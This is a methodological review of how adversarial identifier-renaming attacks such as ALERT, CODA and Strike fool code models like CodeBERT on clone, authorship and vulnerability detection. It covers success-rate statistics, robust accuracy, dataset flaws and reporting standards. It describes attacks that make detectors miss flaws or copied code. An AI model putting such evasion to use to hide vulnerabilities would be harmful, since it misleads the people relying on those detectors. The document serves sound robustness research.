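Three other studies ran ALERT against CodeBERT on BigCloneBench. Zhang and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 28.67%, *XOXO* 19.32%, and Awal and colleagues 15.9%. The number of queries does not seem to explain the spread, since ALERT averaged 2,155 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and 2,264 in Du and colleagues'. The researchers each fine-tuned their own copy of CodeBERT and may have run slightly different versions of ALERT's code. Awal and colleagues used the same models and classification datasets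 as Du and colleagues and got a similar result, so something in the set-up may cause the spread, but nobody has identified what.

CARROT's results vary even more. Against GraphCodeBERT in authorship attribution, Nguyen and colleagues report a success rate of 59.8%, while CODA's evaluation gives 31.68%. The two evaluations used different variants of CARROT, but oddly, the simpler one, which only renames at random, did much better.

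In ALERT's original results for CodeBERT, the attack success rates on clone detection and authorship attribution differ by eight percentage points. This gap is smaller than the difference between two measurements of ALERT on clone detection alone.

### From success rates to robust accuracy

Unlike the attack success rate, robust accuracy reflects how many programs the model got right to begin with. A reader can estimate it from published figures:

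robust accuracy ≈ clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

For ALERT against CodeBERT in vulnerability detection, this gives 63.76% × (1 − 0.5362), or about 30%. The next table applies the formula to ALERT and CODA. Its last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that always predicts the most common class.

| Task | Target model | Clean accuracy | After ALERT | After CODA | Constant answer |
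|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 64% | 30% | 7% | at least 50% |
| Vulnerability detection | GraphCodeBERT | 64% | 15% | 3% | at least 50% |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 97% | 70% | 54% | 50% |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 97% | 90% | 71% | 50% |
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 90% | 58% | 19% | 1.5% |
| Authorship attribution | GraphCodeBERT | 89% | 34% | 7% | 1.5% |

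The estimates for ALERT are slightly too low because Yang and colleagues left programs without a local variable out of the success rate. ALERT cannot change the model's answer on those programs, but the formula assumes it succeeds on them as often as on the rest. In authorship attribution, CodeBERT was right about roughly 119 of the 132 test files, and the published percentages are consistent with ALERT attacking 109 of those and changing the model's answer on 39. That leaves 80 correct answers out of 132, or 61%, while the formula gives 58%. CODA's success rate covers all correctly classified programs, so its estimates do not have this error.

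Robust accuracy widens the gap between clone detection and vulnerability detection, because the vulnerability detector gets so few answers right even before the attack. Robust accuracy also still depends on the dataset. For vulnerability detection on OWASP, the same formula gives CodeBERT a robust accuracy of about 95% under ALERT, compared with 82% for clone detection in the same study.

The last column matters because a classifier can be perfectly robust but useless. Suppose that 55 of 100 functions are safe and a detector labels all 100 safe. It never finds a flaw, but rewriting the code never changes its 55 correct answers, so every attack on it has a success rate of zero and its robust accuracy is 55%. It scores better on both measures than CodeBERT does under ALERT.

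Separate results for each class would reveal such a detector, since its robust accuracy on vulnerable functions is zero. Duan and colleagues report results by class for Strike, and these rule out such a simple bias in CodeBERT. The model correctly identified 905 vulnerable and 837 safe functions before the attack, but only about 7 and 13, respectively, afterwards.

After CODA's attack, CodeBERT attributes only 19% of files to the right author, but that is still more than ten times the accuracy of always naming the same author. Its 54% accuracy in clone detection is barely better than labeling every pair a clone.

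### What else differs between the tasks

Authorship attribution should be easier to attack than the two-class tasks because it has more classes. In a two-class task, an attack must push the model's confidence in the correct class below 50%. With 66 authors, the model may choose the correct one with only 20% confidence, and the attack succeeds once any of the other 65 scores higher. However, the number of classes can't be decisive, because ALERT succeeds against CodeBERT on only 10.04% of programs in problem recognition, which has 104 classes.

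Programming language is harder to rule out as a cause of the differences in attack success rates. Of the three languages in the usual datasets, only C, the language of the vulnerability data, was missing from CodeBERT's pre-training. This could make the model weaker on that data for reasons unrelated to the task. Asgari and colleagues recommend running the same model architecture on several languages to separate weaknesses of the model from effects of the language.

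Program length seems to matter less. In CODA's evaluation, the rank correlation between a program's length and the attack's success was only 0.17, where 1 would mean that success always rises with length. But that figure pools five tasks, so it could hide a stronger effect within one of them. In clone detection, both methods have to share CodeBERT's 512 positions, so if the input is cut off, changes near the end of a long method may never reach the model.

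A renaming attack has more names to change when a program has more variables. In the data that Han and colleagues used, the clone programs had more identifiers on average than the vulnerability functions, so the clone detector should have been easier to attack.

A more plausible advantage for clone detectors is that the attacker controls only half of the input. Duan and colleagues change the first method in each pair and leave the second as it is, as earlier attacks did. Vulnerability detectors and authorship classifiers have no such unaltered code to rely on. Altering both methods would be a reasonable test, since someone who plants copied code in a project may have written the original too.

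The two kinds of clone detection error also differ in how hard they are to cause. An attacker can hide a clone by making one method look less like its partner, and almost any unusual name might help, whereas creating a false clone requires making one of two unrelated methods resemble the other. As a hypothetical example, an attack that succeeded on 50% of true clones and 5% of non-clones would have an overall success rate of 27.5% on a balanced test set, close to ALERT's 27.79%. A company that uses a clone detector to find copied code would care about the success rate on true clones, but the standard measure gives only the average.

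Finally, an attack's strength can change from task to task. BeamAttack searches more narrowly in clone detection, where Du and colleagues set it to keep two partial solutions at each step, than in vulnerability detection, where it keeps three. They also gave it a different order of statements for each task. CODA's high success rates in authorship attribution are more striking because it has far fewer reference programs to imitate there than in the other two tasks.

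### How much could be chance?

For an attack success rate p measured on n programs, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

ALERT succeeded on 35.78% of the 109 authorship attribution files, with a margin of error of 9.0 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly lie between about 27% and 45%. The margin is about 1.4 points for ALERT's clone detection result and 2.3 points for its vulnerability detection result, if the attack covered nearly all the correctly classified programs.

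The eight-point difference between authorship attribution and clone detection on CodeBERT could therefore be due to chance. On GraphCodeBERT, ALERT succeeds on 61.47% of authorship files and 7.96% of clone pairs, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Vulnerability detection on Devign is also clearly easier to attack than clone detection for both models.

The formula probably understates the uncertainty in authorship attribution. It treats the files as independent, but the test set has about two files for each author, and if renaming fools the model on one of a programmer's files, the model may well fail on the other. The formula also leaves out variation from fine-tuning the model again, and the spread in ALERT's clone detection results suggests that differences between experiments can be much larger than sampling error.

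Comparisons between two attacks can be more precise when both are run on the same programs, because each program's difficulty affects both attacks. Duan and colleagues used a paired permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two attacks' results on randomly chosen programs and checks how often a gap as large as the real one appears. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, Strike's lead over the best competing attack was statistically significant in all nine combinations of task and model. Results for clone detection and vulnerability detection can't be paired this way when the two tasks use different programs.

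### Wrong labels and shortcuts

An attack success rate also relies on correct dataset labels. Suppose a safe function is labeled "vulnerable" and the detector classifies it as vulnerable. The function then counts as correctly classified and is included in the attack. If renaming a variable changes the prediction to "safe", the attack counts as a success even though the new prediction is correct.

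Some of Devign's labels could be wrong, because they come from commits, and a commit that repairs a flaw may also change functions that never contained it. If one label in ten were wrong, a perfect detector would have a measured accuracy of 90%. CodeBERT's accuracy is 63.76%, so mislabelling on that scale could explain only part of its errors. The wrong labels could also distort training, since the detector would have to fit labels unrelated to flaws.

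A model can also learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset without being the reason for it. BigCloneBench makes this easy because its pairs cover only ten functionalities. A clone detector could learn which words usually occur in code for each functionality, then classify two methods as clones if both contain the words for the same one. Chen and colleagues found that GraphCodeBERT still recognised clones after they scrambled the token order, which fits this explanation.

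Yang and colleagues also sampled pairs at random, so the same method can appear in training and testing with different partners. A detector might then recognise a familiar method instead of comparing the two methods in a pair. Prompted models are not trained on these pairs, and in Xu and colleagues' tests they did much worse on BigCloneBench than on contest programs, even before any rewriting. The fine-tuned detectors have evidently learned something specific to BigCloneBench, either its definition of a clone or a shortcut.

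A model could look robust because it relies on a shortcut that the attack can't alter. Renaming attacks such as ALERT can't change the names of library functions, because the program would stop working. A clone detector that relied mainly on shared library calls could therefore resist ALERT well but fail to recognize two methods that do the same job with different libraries. This may partly explain the low success rates on BigCloneBench, although none of the attacks described here tested it. An attack could test it by replacing one library call with an equivalent.

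The near-perfect results on OWASP and Juliet raise the same doubt, because both are collections of purpose-written test programs. If their vulnerable and safe versions follow different patterns, for example in how they arrange their functions, a detector could learn the pattern and ignore the flaw. ALERT's 0.14% success rate on Juliet would then show only that the pattern does not depend on variable names, and would be little evidence of whether renaming could hide a flaw in real software. Neither Devign nor Juliet therefore gives a trustworthy figure for vulnerability detection as a whole.

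### Which functions did Strike attack?

The choice between Devign and Juliet matters most for Strike, because its published description contains evidence for both. Duan and colleagues say their vulnerability data came from the Juliet C suite, but their total of 27,318 functions and CodeBERT's clean accuracy of 63.76% match Devign exactly.

Nothing about Juliet suggests those numbers. The C and C++ part of version 1.3 has 64,099 test cases, according to *Juliet 1.3 Changes From 1.2* by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Duan and colleagues cite an older version and could have taken a sample, but that sample would have to be exactly the same size as Devign.

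ALERT's success rate in Duan and colleagues' experiment is also close to its rate on Devign. It succeeds against CodeBERT on 50.49% of the functions in their experiment, compared with 53.62% on Devign in ALERT's original evaluation and 0.14% on the Java part of Juliet. C and Java programs may behave differently, but the first two figures are much closer than one would expect from unrelated data.

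The execution tests, however, suggest that the functions came from Juliet rather than FFmpeg or QEMU, because Duan and colleagues put each altered function back into its original Juliet source file. They report that 1,742 functions were eligible for these tests with CodeBERT as the target. That is 63.76% of the 2,732 test functions, so the execution tests and the attack results appear to use the same test set.

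A copied line in the table of datasets would therefore not explain the conflict, because the number of eligible functions is consistent with the accuracy. The Juliet sample may match Devign in size and CodeBERT may reach the same accuracy on both, but that would be a remarkable coincidence. Alternatively, the attack results may come from Devign, and the description of the execution tests may be wrong about which functions were tested. Duan and colleagues have released Strike's implementation, and the data files behind the experiments should show which explanation is right.

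While the source of the functions remains unclear, Strike's lead over CODA within the same experiment is still meaningful, because both attacks ran on the same functions. Comparing Strike's 98.88% against CodeBERT with CODA's 89.58% in its original evaluation is less reliable. If the functions came from Devign, the evidence that Strike's changes preserve behaviour may not apply to them, and if they came from Juliet, the two figures were measured on different kinds of program.

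### How often researchers study each task

Of the 45 papers Asgari and colleagues reviewed, 29% covered clone detection, 18% authorship attribution and 13.5% vulnerability detection. The vulnerability detection figure is probably too low to compare with the others, because the review counts defect detection separately, also at 13.5%, and some of those papers use Devign. Together, the two categories cover 11 papers, or 24%.

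Only six of the 45 papers in their classification cover clone detection, authorship attribution and either vulnerability or defect detection, so few studies allow a comparison across all three tasks. These six are also among the eight authorship papers, so most of that literature comes from researchers who tested one attack on a standard set of tasks. BigCloneBench and Devign each appear in five papers. Repeated use makes results easier to compare, but a defect in one dataset can affect several papers in the same way, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence than it seems.

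Even the measures differ between papers. Asgari and colleagues found more than 60 names for evaluation metrics, many of them used in only one or two papers. Twelve papers use some form of attack success rate. Few researchers report confidence intervals or test whether their differences are statistically significant.

### What a fair comparison would report

Much of the uncertainty would disappear if researchers published a few more counts. For every task and model, a reader needs:

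- the number of test programs, how many the model classified correctly and how many of those the attack could alter;
- the number of correct predictions that the attack overturned, separately for each class where there are only two;
- the accuracy of the best constant answer;
- the results of random edits of the same kind and number;
- the query limit, which should be the same for every task.

The first two items are enough to calculate the attack success rate and robust accuracy exactly. The random edits would help distinguish a model that is unstable under any change from one that fails only against a careful search. Asgari and colleagues also ask researchers to release their models' raw predictions, so others can recalculate the results, and to publish lists that show overlap between training and test data.

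Each success rate also needs a range. Asgari and colleagues suggest bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the test programs, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the rate each time. In authorship attribution, sampling authors with all their files would be better than sampling single files, because files by the same person are related. Researchers should also fine-tune each model several times and attack every copy. Otherwise the range would be too narrow to cover differences like the one between 14.48% and 27.79%.

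None of this would separate the effect of the task from that of the data. That would require using the same programs for more than one task. Contest solutions could work for clone detection and authorship attribution, since two solutions to the same problem are clones and each solution has a known author. Du and colleagues already use Google Code Jam for clone detection, and Yang and colleagues use it for authorship attribution, but with different programs. A researcher could fine-tune one CodeBERT on each task with the same training programs, then attack both models on the same test programs with the same candidate names. Any remaining gap could not come from the language, the length of the programs or the number of variables. Adding vulnerability detection would be harder, because someone would first have to find and label the flaws in the contest programs.
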